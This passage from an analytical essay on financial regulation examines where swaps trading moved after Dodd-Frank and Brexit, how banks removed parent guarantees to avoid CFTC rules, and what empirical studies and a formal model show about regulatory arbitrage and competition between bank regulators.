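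Between 2001 and 2004 the American share rose by almost seven points, as the relocation claim predicts. The dollar's share rose by only three points, so something else also contributed to the American gain, and the exemption is a plausible cause.

But London also gained seven points, without a comparable change in its law. Its lead over the United States was 18 points in 2001 and 20 in 2007, so the exemption did not win back the business that dealers had said they might take to London. Both centres gained share mainly from continental Europe. Germany's share fell from 13.9 to 3.2 per cent in three years, and its daily turnover fell from $94 billion to $43 billion while the world total doubled. The euro probably contributed, because banks had less need for a separate desk in each country once a single currency had replaced marks, francs and lire.

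US-owned firms did 37 per cent of the interest-rate derivatives trading in Britain in 1995, according to the Bank of England's *The over-the-counter derivatives markets in the United Kingdom*. By 2007 they did just over half of all over-the-counter derivatives trading there, a total that includes some currency contracts (Bank of England (2007)). So when a trade moved from New York to London, an American bank often kept the profit and the risk.

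### Currencies and working hours

Dealers in each city mostly trade the currencies their customers use. In the BIS's *Triennial Central Bank Survey 2007*, the last before the crisis, British desks handled 57 per cent of the world's turnover in euro contracts and 81 per cent in sterling, but only 21 per cent in dollars. American desks handled 68 per cent of turnover in dollar contracts and under 3 per cent in euro ones. Dollar contracts made up 88 per cent of American desks' turnover.

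London's working day also helps. A trader there can speak to Tokyo or Singapore early in the morning and to New York in the afternoon, and keeps almost the same hours as Frankfurt and Paris. A New York trader serving a German insurer has to start before dawn.

The American share therefore depends heavily on global demand for dollar interest-rate contracts. These contracts made up about 32 per cent of turnover in 2007 and 31 per cent in 2025. The American share was 24 per cent in both years, although the United States had gone from almost no regulation of swaps to extensive regulation in between.

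### The promise of 2009 and the American rules

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in Pittsburgh that by the end of 2012 dealers should put all standardised over-the-counter derivatives through clearing houses and, where appropriate, trade them on exchanges or electronic platforms. They also wanted dealers to report every contract to a central database, and regulators to require more capital for contracts that stayed outside clearing houses. This common minimum standard was loose, because each government had to write its own rules and nobody could penalise a government that missed the deadline.

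Congress moved first. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 gave the CFTC authority over most swaps, and the agency turned the promise into three requirements:

- **Reporting.** From the end of 2012, dealers had to send the terms of their swaps to a database, which published prices and sizes, often within minutes.
- **Clearing.** From March 2013, the most active firms had to put common interest-rate swaps through a clearing house, which pays if either side defaults.
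- **Platform trading.** From February 2014, firms had to trade the most common swaps on a swap execution facility, a regulated electronic platform. A customer there had to ask at least two dealers for a price, and later at least three, where it might previously have telephoned one.

Non-financial companies hedging their own risks could avoid the clearing and platform requirements.

The clearing rule allowed firms to clear swaps outside the United States. American firms could use the biggest clearing house for swaps, which was in London, because it had registered with the CFTC. This was a market-access rule that regulated a foreign firm without requiring it to move. *The OTC interest rate derivatives market in 2013* (2013), an article in the BIS's quarterly review, found that regulation had already led dealers to clear more of their contracts.

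### JPMorgan in London

The act covered activity abroad only if it had a "direct and significant connection" with American commerce, or if a firm was using it to evade the rules. In 2012, while the CFTC was deciding what that meant, traders in JPMorgan's London investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, repeatedly cited this case and AIG's London-run swaps unit as evidence that losses on trades made abroad reach the United States.

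JPMorgan's shareholders bore the loss from its London office, and the bank was profitable enough that year to absorb it. The case is a good example of who bears a loss, but it is less useful as an argument for the particular rules, since neither clearing nor platform trading forbids a bank from taking a huge position. The London office was also part of the American bank itself, which made it an easier case than a foreign subsidiary with its own capital and regulator.

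In July 2013 the CFTC published guidance on how its swaps rules applied abroad. It treated a foreign branch of an American bank as American. It also covered many of a foreign subsidiary's swaps if the American parent guaranteed them. Firms could often follow another country's rules instead if those rules were comparable.

### The warnings

Wall Street's trade groups argued that foreign customers would take their swaps to European and Asian banks if dealing with an American bank meant following American rules. This was mainly a claim about losing business to foreign rivals. In June 2013 the House of Representatives voted 301 to 124 for a bill that would have let firms trading in most of the large foreign markets follow local rules. The Senate never took it up.

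That April, the finance ministers of several countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, had raised a different concern with the US Treasury, warning that overlapping national rules were starting to split the global market.

In June 2011, Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, used the claim that swaps trading would relocate to argue for a stricter standard everywhere. He told bankers in Atlanta that unless countries agreed on margin for uncleared derivatives, the risk would concentrate wherever oversight was weakest. Regulators agreed on such a standard in September 2013 and began to phase it in three years later.

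### What happened to the American share

By April 2013, reporting and the first stage of clearing had begun. The American share of trading had fallen by one point since 2010, while the share in dollar contracts had fallen by four, so if anything American desks kept more of the trading than one would expect. By April 2016, all three requirements were in force, and the American share had risen to 41 per cent. American desks had almost doubled their daily turnover, from $628 billion to $1.24 trillion.

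The rules did not cause this boom. Trading in dollar contracts more than doubled between the two surveys, while trading in euro contracts fell by over 40 per cent. The Federal Reserve had started to raise interest rates, but the European Central Bank was keeping its rates around zero, so people had less reason to hedge against changes in euro rates.

A better test is where dealers traded dollar contracts, because those were the ones New York could most easily lose. Desks in Britain handled 21 per cent of this trading in 2007 and 14 per cent in 2016, according to BIS's *OTC interest rate derivatives turnover in April 2019* (2019). If American rules had been driving dollar swaps to London, Britain's share should have risen.

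It did go up, to 33 per cent, by 2019. This figure is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the rules were harmless, but a change in what banks reported explains part of the rise. Suppose a customer buys a $100 million swap from a bank's London desk, which passes the risk to colleagues in New York through an identical internal swap. One order has produced two contracts, and the survey's totals depend on whether the bank reports the second. Many dealers that had left these internal trades out in 2016 included them in 2019. Trades between parts of the same group rose from 15 to 24 per cent of world turnover, but American desks reported a smaller share of them than before. The BIS says the American share fell partly because of this.

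Nobody has published 2016 shares that correct for this, so part of the swing may have been real. The timing still fits poorly with the relocation claim, because the American clearing and platform rules were already two or three years old in 2016 and the share fell only after that.

Two later changes also had little to do with the rules of 2010. At the end of 2021 banks stopped publishing most versions of Libor, the interest rate on which many contracts depended. Daily turnover in dollar forward rate agreements, which fix an interest rate for a single future period, fell from $1.3 trillion in 2019 to $26 billion in 2022. Then, between 2022 and 2025, turnover in euro contracts nearly doubled while turnover in dollar contracts grew by 7 per cent, which reduced the American share to 24 per cent. The BIS's *OTC interest rate derivatives turnover in April 2025* (2025) suggests that some dollar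 trading had moved to exchanges, where turnover in dollar contracts rose by 83 per cent. The main exchange for these contracts is in Chicago, so that trading probably stayed in the United States even though the survey no longer counted it. But *Geographical shifts in turnover and the migration of euro contracts to Germany* (2025), another article in the BIS's quarterly review, reports that some dollar swap trading did move to other countries.

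### Removing the guarantee

The banks found a way round the rules that needed no change of location at all. Michael Greenberger, a law professor at the University of Maryland who had worked under Brooksley Born at the CFTC, set it out in *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy* (2018). In his account it went like this:

1. The 2013 guidance covered a foreign subsidiary's swaps if the American parent guaranteed them. A footnote implied that without a guarantee the subsidiary would generally count as foreign.
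2. Within weeks, the dealers' trade group, ISDA, had given its members standard wording to remove the guarantee from their contracts.
3. A bank's London subsidiary could then sign new swaps with other foreign firms without following the American rules on clearing, platforms and public reporting.
4. Staff in New York could still negotiate the swap and assign it to London afterwards.

This is almost pure regulatory arbitrage, because the bank, the customer and often the salesperson stayed the same and only a clause in the contract changed.

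It is harder to say whether the risk stayed the same. Suppose the London subsidiary has $5 billion of capital and loses $8 billion. The parent loses its $5 billion either way, and a guarantee determines whether it or the customers bear the other $3 billion. Greenberger thinks the parent would pay even without a guarantee, because customers of the rest of the group would leave if it refused, and that taxpayers might end up supporting the parent. Citigroup did something similar in December 2007, when it took $49 billion of assets from its structured investment vehicles onto its balance sheet although no contract required it to.

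But Greenberger goes too far in treating the manoeuvre as nullifying the law, because the banks escaped only some of the rules on how to trade, and only for some of their customers. A London subsidiary still faced British capital rules, and the Federal Reserve still supervised the whole group. The subsidiary's swaps with American customers remained under the CFTC's rules. Dealers also had their own reasons to clear many swaps, including lower capital requirements.

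The CFTC tried several times to deal with this. In November 2013 its staff announced that the trading rules would apply to a foreign dealer's swaps if people in the United States regularly arranged them, but the staff immediately postponed enforcement and kept postponing it for years. Trade groups sued over the July 2013 guidance, and in September 2014 a federal judge let most of it stand.

In May 2016 the CFTC adopted a tougher test for margin on uncleared swaps. The test covered any foreign subsidiary included in its American parent's group accounts, with or without a guarantee. Removing a guarantee is much easier for a bank than taking a large subsidiary out of its accounts. That October the CFTC proposed using the same test for some of its other rules, including dealer registration, but it never adopted the proposal.

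In July 2020, under new leadership, the CFTC withdrew the earlier proposal and voted 3 to 2 for a narrower rule. An unguaranteed subsidiary would face closer oversight only if it posed a significant risk to a very large American parent. The rule also excluded subsidiaries of bank holding companies that the Federal Reserve supervised, which left out the subsidiaries of the big Wall Street banks that had prompted the concern. The agency also dropped the 2013 staff position on American salespeople. Together, these decisions made permanent most of a gap that had existed for seven years.

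None of this shows up in the BIS table. If a New York salesperson sold a swap and booked it in London, the survey counted it as American before and after the bank removed the guarantee. The table shows that the people who did the trading mostly stayed where they were, but it doesn't measure how much trading escaped the rules.

### The study of platform trading

*Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (2020), by Evangelos Benos, Richard Payne and Michalis Vasios, uses records of individual trades to study the effects of the platform rule. The paper began as research at the Bank of England. The rule covered only some swaps and bound American firms, so it affected dollar swaps much more than euro ones. The economists compared the contracts that moved most heavily onto platforms with a control group, before and after the change. Anything that affected the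 whole market, such as a jump in interest rates, should then have cancelled out.

Measures of liquidity, meaning how cheaply and easily one can trade, improved by 12 to 19 per cent more for the affected contracts than for the control group. An earlier version of the paper estimated that dealers' customers saved $3 million to $4 million a day on the dollar swaps the rule covered, or $750 million to $1 billion over a year of about 250 trading days. Benos and his colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger competition between dealers, which makes sense if customers have to ask several of them for a price.

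The rule was costly to dealers, as they complained, but a good part of what they lost was money their customers no longer had to pay. Many of those customers were American pension funds and asset managers. A country that dropped such a rule to keep dealers at home would therefore make its own savers pay more.

The study also found that after the platforms opened, dealers moved the euro swaps they traded with one another from American desks to European ones. This was easy because large dealers already had desks on both sides of the Atlantic. The study concludes that they moved to protect their market power. American platforms had to admit any eligible firm, so other traders could enter a market the dealers had kept to themselves. In Europe, the dealers could continue trading privately.

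J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became its chairman, complained in January 2015 that the platform rules were leading foreign firms to avoid trading with Americans. He was right about euro swaps between dealers, but New York had little at stake in them. Euro contracts were less than 5 per cent of American desks' turnover in 2007, so losing all of them would have reduced the United States' 24 per cent share by about one point.

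The 2010 rules therefore changed where some contracts were booked and moved some euro swaps trading elsewhere. They also made trading cheaper for customers. Judging by the table, the main business of trading dollar swaps stayed in New York until at least 2016.

### Europe catches up

Europe had made the same promise as the United States in Pittsburgh but was slower to keep it, so the gap between their rules was likely to be temporary. The European Union required firms to report derivatives from February 2014, to clear common interest-rate swaps from June 2016 and to trade them on platforms from January 2018. These rules applied in London because Britain was still a member.

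After January 2018 a dealer gained much less by moving a standard swap from New York to London, because it usually had to clear the swap and trade it on a platform in either city. The CFTC and the European Commission also agreed to accept many of each other's platforms. Differences remained, especially over how quickly dealers had to publish prices, and a London subsidiary's trades with some customers outside Europe could still escape both sets of rules. The American share of trading fell from 41 per cent in 2016 to 33 per cent in 2019, whereas it should have recovered after European rules tightened if looser rules there had been holding it down. Reporting changes make the two figures harder to compare, but they do not support the relocation claim.

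Britain's departure from the European Union then provided a much clearer case of rules moving swaps trading. Britain kept nearly the same rules, but from January 2021 the Union did not recognise British platforms as equivalent to its own. EU firms therefore had to trade the standard swaps on platforms in the Union or in a country it did recognise, such as the United States. Between 2019 and 2022, turnover in euro swaps in Britain fell by 18 per cent (Euronews, 2022), while dealers in Germany and France expanded. The BIS's *OTC interest rate derivatives turnover in April 2022* (2022) describes this as a shift of euro swaps from Britain to the euro area. The euro area's share of all interest-rate derivatives trading rose from 3.5 per cent in 2019 to 11 per cent in 2022 and 14 per cent in 2025. Germany's share rose from under 1 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

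That is a larger shift than any that can be traced to the Dodd-Frank Act, and the business moved towards the jurisdiction imposing the restriction. The Union could tell its own firms where to trade, and their dealers followed to keep them as customers. This demanding rule drew business in, contrary to the warning from New York's dealers that such rules push it out, though European firms lost access to the deepest market in their own currency.

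London nevertheless had half the world market again in 2025. Euro trading had grown so fast that Britain strengthened its lead even as more euro swaps moved to the continent, as ISDA's *Reshaping the Global IRD Landscape* points out.

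## Statistical evidence on regulatory arbitrage and races to the bottom

Swaps are only one market, and most of the other cases so far are memorable because a bank failed or threatened to leave. Economists have tried to find out what usually happens by comparing hundreds of banks, thousands of takeovers and most of the world's countries. Some ask whether business moves towards looser rules. Others ask whether banks then take more risk, or whether regulators loosen their rules in response to one another. These are separate questions, because money can move to a country with looser rules without anyone taking more risk, and without any regulator having changed a rule to attract it.

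### Lending and takeovers across borders

*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) gives the broadest evidence that bank money moves towards looser rules. Houston, Lin and Ma used BIS figures on the loans and investments that banks from 26 mostly rich countries held in 120 other countries between 1996 and 2007. They tested whether these holdings grew faster when the bank's home country had stricter rules or the borrower's country had looser ones. The tests allowed for income, distance, shared language and lasting differences between countries.

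Both turned out to be true. The average holding grew by 2.9 per cent a year. Growth was about 0.8 percentage points lower if the borrower's country had capital rules that were stricter by one standard deviation (a measure of how much countries typically differ), and about 1 point higher if the bank's home country did. So if French banks had €100 billion in a country and were adding €2.9 billion a year, loosening that country's capital rules by one standard deviation might raise the figure to €3.7 billion.

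That effect is noticeable, but other factors mattered more. In a related test on each country's total inflows, a one-standard-deviation improvement in lenders' legal rights went with about 6 points more growth, while an equally large increase in the financial information banks had to publish went with 1.2 points less. Differences in regulation also had much larger effects when the borrower's country was rich and had strong property rights. Banks seem to like light rules where courts will make borrowers pay. This fits the finding of some listings studies that investors pay more for companies under strict American law.

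These figures provide less clear evidence on the relocation claim. The BIS data classify loans by the bank's nationality, so a loan from an American bank's London office to a British bank counts as American lending to Britain. The data therefore cannot show whether any bankers or head offices moved. They also do not show that the home country lost anything, because a French bank that lends more in Poland may still be lending as much in France as before.

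Houston and colleagues also found that, among 301 large banks, those from strict countries were more likely to have subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules. The data were from 2008 only, so they could not show why a bank had opened there. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks’ International Lending Flows* (2015) adds some evidence on timing. Between 2003 and 2013, American banks were more likely to enter markets with laxer capital and disclosure rules, and more likely to leave markets that restricted what banks could do.

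In *Regulatory arbitrage and cross-border bank acquisitions*, later published in the *Journal of Finance*, Karolyi and Taboada (2013) compared 916 cross-border purchases of a controlling stake in a bank with 7,297 domestic ones, covering 78 countries from 1995 to 2012. Cross-border buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the countries of the banks they bought. On average, buyers from any one foreign country made 0.69 per cent of a country's bank acquisitions in a given year. The share was about 0.92 per cent if the gap between the two countries' restrictions on bank activities was one standard deviation wider.

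Karolyi and Taboada then tested whether this was harmful, reasoning that investors should dislike the deals if banks were buying foreign rivals in order to gamble. But shares in the target bank rose by 12.6 per cent around the announcement when the buyer came from a stricter country, and by 4.5 per cent when it did not. The difference was statistically significant only once they controlled for other features of the deals, and the estimated effect was then tiny. They also found no sign that such takeovers made the buyers' or targets' competitors more dangerous to the financial system. They concluded that banks were mostly escaping costly rules to do profitable business, and that the target might gain from an owner used to stricter supervision. Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, adds that buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the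 countries with the weakest rules.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that banks seek out the weakest supervisor they can find. It is much weaker evidence that the deals were good for the public, because a bank's shareholders can gain from risks that taxpayers will have to cover. Karolyi and Taboada acknowledge that buyers might extract such a subsidy. Depfa's shareholders, for example, sold the bank a year before Germany rescued it. Karolyi and Taboada also summarise a study of 165 European bank mergers by Carbo, Kane and Rodriguez, which found signs that buyers were gaining from government safety nets.

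### How the studies measure strictness

Both of these international studies use surveys by the economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine, who asked banking regulators more than 300 questions about their rules. Researchers turn the answers into indices. The capital index, for example, reflects whether a country uses Basel risk weights, whether banks must deduct unrealised losses, and whether someone can found a bank with borrowed money. It does not measure how much capital banks must hold.

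An index like this records rules and powers well, but it is a poor measure of whether regulators use them. Questions about legal powers would not reveal how gently the FSA treated RBS, for example. If regulators compete mainly by supervising banks leniently, these studies will miss much of that competition. Random errors in the indices would also make the effect of regulation look smaller than it was.

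The timing is also imprecise. Houston and colleagues applied survey answers about the rules at the end of 2002 to every year from 2000 to 2003, so some of the lending came before the rules that are supposed to explain it. They report that shifting the periods by a year made little difference.

A harder problem is reverse causation. A government may tighten its rules in response to a surge of foreign lending, which would make loose rules seem less attractive to banks than they are. Or it may loosen them as part of wider reforms that would have attracted foreign banks anyway, which would make loose rules seem more attractive than they are. Economists try to solve this with an instrument, something that affects the outcome only through a country's rules. Houston and colleagues used, among other things, a country's latitude, its ethnic divisions and how long it had been independent. Karolyi and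 Taboada used the share of banks that the government owned in 1970 and the number of banking crises in the following two decades.

Their findings held up, but the instruments are not very convincing, because ethnic divisions or a history of banking crises could easily affect foreign banks' interest in a country for reasons unrelated to its regulations. Both sets of authors admit they cannot rule out reverse causation.

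### How much lending escaped British capital rules

Britain offers a better test, because the FSA set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank and often changed it. The minimums ranged from 8 to 23 per cent of risk-weighted assets. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek used these changes to study how lending responded between 1998 and 2007.

They needed changes in a bank's requirement to be unrelated to the quality of its loans, since otherwise bad loans might explain both a higher requirement and a fall in lending. Under light-touch supervision, the FSA based its decisions mostly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, so it rarely reacted to the loans themselves. Changes in a bank's requirement were not correlated with changes in the loans it wrote off.

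When the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to British companies outside finance fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The rule covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' branches, which followed their home country's requirement, typically 8 per cent. Aiyar and colleagues found that when regulated banks cut lending by 1 per cent, branches lending to the same industries increased theirs by about 3 per cent.

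The branches were much smaller than the regulated banks, so their extra lending offset only part of the reduction. The sample had 104 regulated banks with average lending of £9.5 billion, or £988 billion in all. A 1 per cent cut would remove about £9.9 billion. The 173 branches lent an average of £630 million, or £109 billion in all, and a 3 per cent increase would add back about £3.3 billion, roughly a third of the reduction.

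The true leakage was probably somewhat larger, because companies could also borrow directly from banks abroad or sell bonds. Aiyar and colleagues expected these routes to matter less for most firms, since lenders need local knowledge to judge such firms. The estimate also describes small changes to individual banks' requirements. If Britain had raised everyone's requirement by five percentage points, foreign banks would have had a much stronger reason to expand their branches.

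Very little of this was relocation in the usual sense, since the borrower and the branch that made the new loan both stayed in Britain. Some of the shift happened inside a single company. In early results, Aiyar and colleagues found that when a subsidiary's requirement rose, foreign groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch. They did so more than unrelated banks took business from one another. This was regulatory arbitrage by relabelling, much like the removal of parent guarantees from London swaps.

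The leak also has a fairly simple remedy. Basel III includes an extra capital requirement that a country can raise during a lending boom, and other countries are supposed to apply it to their own banks' loans there, so the foreign branch has no advantage. This works like a market-access rule, except that the home regulator enforces it.

A larger project suggests that the British result is towards the high end. In 2017 Claudia Buch and Linda Goldberg summarised work by researchers at fifteen central banks and two international organisations, who ran similar tests on data about individual banks. They found that changes in one country's rules sometimes affected lending in another. The effect depended on the type of rule and the condition of the bank, and was not large on average. They warned that they had probably understated it, because the project measured changes in existing lending and so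 missed banks entering or leaving a country, and because few governments had tightened rules during booms in the years it covered.

### Riskier lending abroad

If a strict rule at home makes a bank lend more abroad, the new loans might still be sound. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, tested whether they were in central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking system. They combined data on 9,617 firms in 16 countries with a map of bank branches in 1,976 towns and villages, covering 2004 and 2007.

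They compared places within the same country. Subsidiaries of Austrian, Belgian and French banks dominated Czech banking, for example. Suppose an Austrian-owned bank dominates one Czech town and a Belgian-owned bank another. Czech rules apply in both, so if risky firms can borrow more easily in one, the rules in the parent bank's home country may be the reason.

Ongena and colleagues found that banks were more willing to lend to risky firms abroad if their home country restricted them from activities such as insurance, property and securities trading. High capital standards at home had a similar effect, though they describe it as weaker in the version published in 2013. The effects were larger where supervision at home was poor. Ongena and colleagues suggest that when a rule reduces a bank's profits at home, the bank tries to make up for it elsewhere.

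But they also found that banks took more risk abroad if their home country made it easy for new competitors to enter, which is a looser rule. The stricter rules and easier entry both reduce profits at home, so a government could not stop its banks from taking risks abroad just by deregulating.

The study has important gaps. Its data show which banks had branches near a firm, but not which bank had accepted or refused it. The study also measured how risky borrowers looked beforehand and did not track how many loans went bad. Some lending to risky firms was surely useful in a region where small firms struggled to get credit.

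In a doctoral dissertation, Sondershaus (2022) reports that banks operating under many different regulatory regimes had a higher risk of default and were more likely to receive state aid. Size may explain part of this, since big banks operate in more countries and governments are more willing to rescue them. The evidence on conduits is much more direct, because the study of their guarantees traced nearly all the losses to the sponsors.

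Most of these data are old. Ichiue notes in a presentation on international banking that Houston and colleagues and Ongena and colleagues both used data ending in 2007 or 2008. Since then, banks have had to hold far more capital, and supervisors pay more attention to what happens inside a banking group. *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures, and risk-taking*, a Dutch central bank paper by Cuijpers and Vlahu (2026), studies limits on how much one part of a bank can owe another. These limits constrain how a multinational bank moves capital between countries.

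### Whether regulators copy one another

Houston and colleagues compared surveys from 1999 and 2006 and found that most countries had tightened restrictions on what banks could do. Mexico, Belgium, Oman and Romania were among the exceptions. The tightening gives some reason to doubt their suggestion that the paper's results may point to a destructive race to the bottom, because one would expect a general race to loosen rules of this kind. The surveys do not rule out a race in enforcement, which is where Britain and the United States loosened most.

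Countries that change their rules at the same time may be competing for business, but they may also be learning from one another or reacting to the same crisis. Houston and colleagues cite research showing that regulators adopt a policy as it comes to look like best practice elsewhere. To identify competition, a researcher has to show that a government responds more to rule changes by its commercial rivals than to those by other countries.

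In 2004, the political scientists Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins tested whether governments loosen controls on currency and on the movement of money across borders when their rivals do. They found that governments sometimes did so in response to economic competition, but that they also responded to the policies of countries with similar cultures, which Simmons and Elkins interpreted as learning. Abolishing exchange controls is quite different from letting a bank run with little capital, so we can't assume this finding applies to bank supervision.

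The United States provides evidence on supervisors within one country, because a bank there can choose a national or state charter, which helps determine its supervisor. In March 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised and also supervised AIG. The switch looked terrible afterwards, although Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before it.

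Countrywide may not have been typical. The economist Richard Rosen studied banks that changed supervisors between 1983 and 1999 and judged the choice to be mostly beneficial, because banks that switched tended to earn more afterwards without becoming riskier. However, his data ended before the mortgage boom. Banks also choose when to switch, so a bank that switched when it had a promising new strategy might have done well under its old supervisor too.

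Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared federal and state bank supervisors in a 2014 study. The two take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the banks cannot choose their examiner. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. In states where supervisors were especially lenient, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the government aid they received in the crisis.

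This is the best evidence that supervisors applying much the same rules can differ greatly in strictness, and that leniency is costly, but it is not evidence that the states were competing for banks. The four economists attribute the difference mainly to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to their having fewer resources. A state official may go easy on a bank to protect local borrowers without considering rival states.

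### When a common standard helps

Because the data show so little about regulators' motives, economists have used formal models to work out when competition should lead regulators to loosen rules. Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez published an early model in 2006. Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024), in *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, describe that model as perhaps the first to formalise the fear of a race to the bottom.

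In the 2006 model, a bank can operate in either of two countries but follows only its home country's rules. A strict regulator therefore puts its own banks at a disadvantage in both markets, and part of the benefit of its strictness goes to the other country's banks. Each regulator ignores that benefit, so both set their standards too low. A common standard solves this, but it stops countries from choosing the rules that suit them.

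Suppose one country's ideal capital requirement is 12 per cent and another's is 8 per cent. If competition pushes them down to 9 and 5, each ends up 3 points below its ideal. A common standard of 10 per cent would leave each only 2 points away, so both might accept it. If competition pushes them down only to 11 and 7, each is 1 point below its ideal, and the common standard would take it further away. A common standard is therefore most useful for countries that want similar rules and whose banks compete closely.

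The result depends heavily on banks being able to operate abroad under their home country's rules, roughly as Landsbanki did when it opened branches in Britain. In a 2024 model by Saleem Bahaj and Frédéric Malherbe, which Cañón Salazar and colleagues summarise, banks must meet the capital rules of the country where they lend. This limits the race to the bottom, and a country that raises its requirement does not necessarily lose bank capital. A market-access rule follows the same logic because it applies where a firm does business.

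A common capital standard can fail if countries still differ in how readily they rescue banks. In Viral Acharya's 2003 model, banks in the country that rescues more readily take more risk and drive banks elsewhere out of business, and regulators in other countries then become more willing to rescue their own banks.

### The Bank of England model

Cañón Salazar and colleagues study what happens if a government tells its financial regulator to give more weight to growth, which is closer to the question British ministers faced in 2023. In their model, two regulators each choose how strict to be. Strictness covers everything from capital requirements to how intrusively supervisors behave. Stricter rules cost a bank more but make it less likely to fail. Some banks will stay in one country whatever happens, while others go wherever the rules are lightest. Any bank can threaten to leave, and the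 regulators cannot tell which banks would actually do so.

The value a regulator places on having one more bank is

W = α[R − g(1 + R) − t] − (1 − α)Lg

Here R is the return on a successful project costing 1, g is the chance that the project and the bank fail, and t is the cost of the rules. L is the damage a failure does to others, and α is the weight the regulator gives to growth, from 0 to 1. The first part is the expected gain from the bank's business, and the second is the expected damage. The regulator wants to maximise W times the number of banks it attracts.

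Suppose every bank finances a project of $100 million that earns $20 million if it succeeds, and a failure does $200 million of damage. Strict rules cost each bank $6 million and leave a 1 per cent chance of failure. Lax rules cost $2 million and leave a 3 per cent chance. The expected gain is then $12.8 million per bank under strict rules and $14.4 million under lax ones, while the expected damage is $2 million and $6 million. The value of a bank to the regulator depends on its weight on growth:

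| Weight on growth | Value under strict rules | Value under lax rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.40 | 4.20 |
| 0.8 | 9.84 | 10.32 |

Now suppose there are 100 banks, of which 30 will always stay in country A, 30 will always stay in country B, and 40 can move. B's regulator has a weight of 0.8 and prefers lax rules. If A's regulator has a weight of 0.3, it can stay strict and keep 30 banks worth 2.44 each, or 73 in total. If it sets rules slightly looser than B's, it gets 70 banks worth about 0.12 each, or 8 in total, so it would rather let the mobile banks go. Neither regulator sets looser rules than it would have chosen in a closed economy.

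If A's government raises its regulator's weight on growth to 0.5, staying strict is worth 162 to the regulator and undercutting B is worth about 294, so A competes. B responds by loosening further, and so does A, until a bank is worth only 2.3 to A's regulator. At that point, 70 banks under loose rules are worth no more to it than the 30 it can keep under strict ones, so it returns to strict rules. B can then tighten as well, which gives A a reason to undercut it again. Because no pair of fixed policies is stable, each regulator in the model chooses at random from a range of policies, so that the other can't predict its choice.

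The lowest point of that range depends on A, the more cautious regulator, because B has no reason to go lower than A will follow. So if B becomes even keener on growth, the lowest point stays where it was, and A competes less because it expects to lose. If A becomes keener on growth, the lowest point falls and both regulators tend to loosen. The lowest point also falls if more banks become mobile. With only 20 banks tied to each country, A would keep loosening until a bank was worth 1.35 to it. A change in tax or immigration law that makes banks more willing to leave can therefore weaken financial regulation.

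Competition hurts B, the keener regulator, in this model. A can always fall back on strict rules and its own 30 banks, so competing leaves it no worse off. B has to accept looser rules than it wanted in order to keep the mobile banks.

Cañón Salazar and colleagues say that the competition stops short of a race to the bottom, which they define narrowly as at least one regulator adopting the rules that banks like best. Banks would still want some regulation, since they too dislike an unstable market. The cautious regulator does not adopt the banks' preferred rules if a failure would do enough damage or if it gives growth little enough weight. John Thanassoulis, one of the three economists, writes for Warwick Business School that a race to the bottom does follow if regulators think the damage from a failure is small.

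That condition is a serious limitation, because the FSA's leaders worried little about bank failures before 2007, so the restraint the model relies on was weak. The model also counts only the damage each regulator cares about. A regulator in Ireland's position with Depfa, whose rescue Germany paid for, would set L too low even if it judged the risk of failure perfectly. The model treats each country's preferred closed-economy rules as the best outcome for both, which is true only if a failed bank does no harm abroad.

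Its definition of competitive deregulation is also lenient towards governments. A regulator counts as loosening competitively only if its rules are laxer than those it would choose if no banks were mobile. If a government tells the regulator to care less about safety, that baseline falls, so the regulator can loosen its rules without this counting as competitive deregulation. In *Global financial centre and its regulators* (February 2025), Cañón Salazar, Thanassoulis and Tanaka report simulations in which the keener regulator becomes keener still. The expected strictness of the rules for mobile banks first rises slightly, then falls.

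Counts of words about growth and stability in regulators' annual reports from 2013 to 2023 give a crude measure of their priorities. Regulators in Singapore and Hong Kong emphasized growth the most. Those in the European Union and Britain emphasized stability the most, with the United States in between, although Britain's growth score rose after its new objective took effect in 2023. By this measure, Britain has the cautious regulator when it competes with Hong Kong or Singapore, so its new objective is the kind of change that can lead both sides to loosen their rules.

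Cañón Salazar and colleagues think Britain can limit the danger by keeping growth strictly secondary to stability. This is sensible, but the model does not test it, because its regulators weigh the two aims against each other. The researchers also recommend global standards where countries can agree on them, and using strengths such as skills and infrastructure to make a financial centre attractive, so that fewer banks want to leave. Nobody has yet tested the model's main predictions against what regulators did.

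| Study | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Houston and colleagues | Banks' foreign holdings grew faster where rules were looser, especially in countries with strong legal rights | That bankers or head offices moved, or that regulators loosened to attract them |
| *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks’ International Lending Flows* | American banks were likelier to enter markets with laxer capital and disclosure rules | That they reduced their business at home |
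| Karolyi and Taboada | Buyers of foreign banks tended to come from stricter countries, and shareholders of the banks they bought gained | That taxpayers bore no extra risk |
| Aiyar and colleagues | Foreign branches offset about a third of the fall in lending after British capital requirements rose | What a much larger increase would do |
| Buch and Goldberg | Effects of one country's rules on lending elsewhere were uneven and on average small | How often rules led banks to enter or leave a country |
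| Ongena and colleagues | Banks restricted at home lent to riskier firms abroad, more so if home supervision was poor | Whether those loans caused losses |
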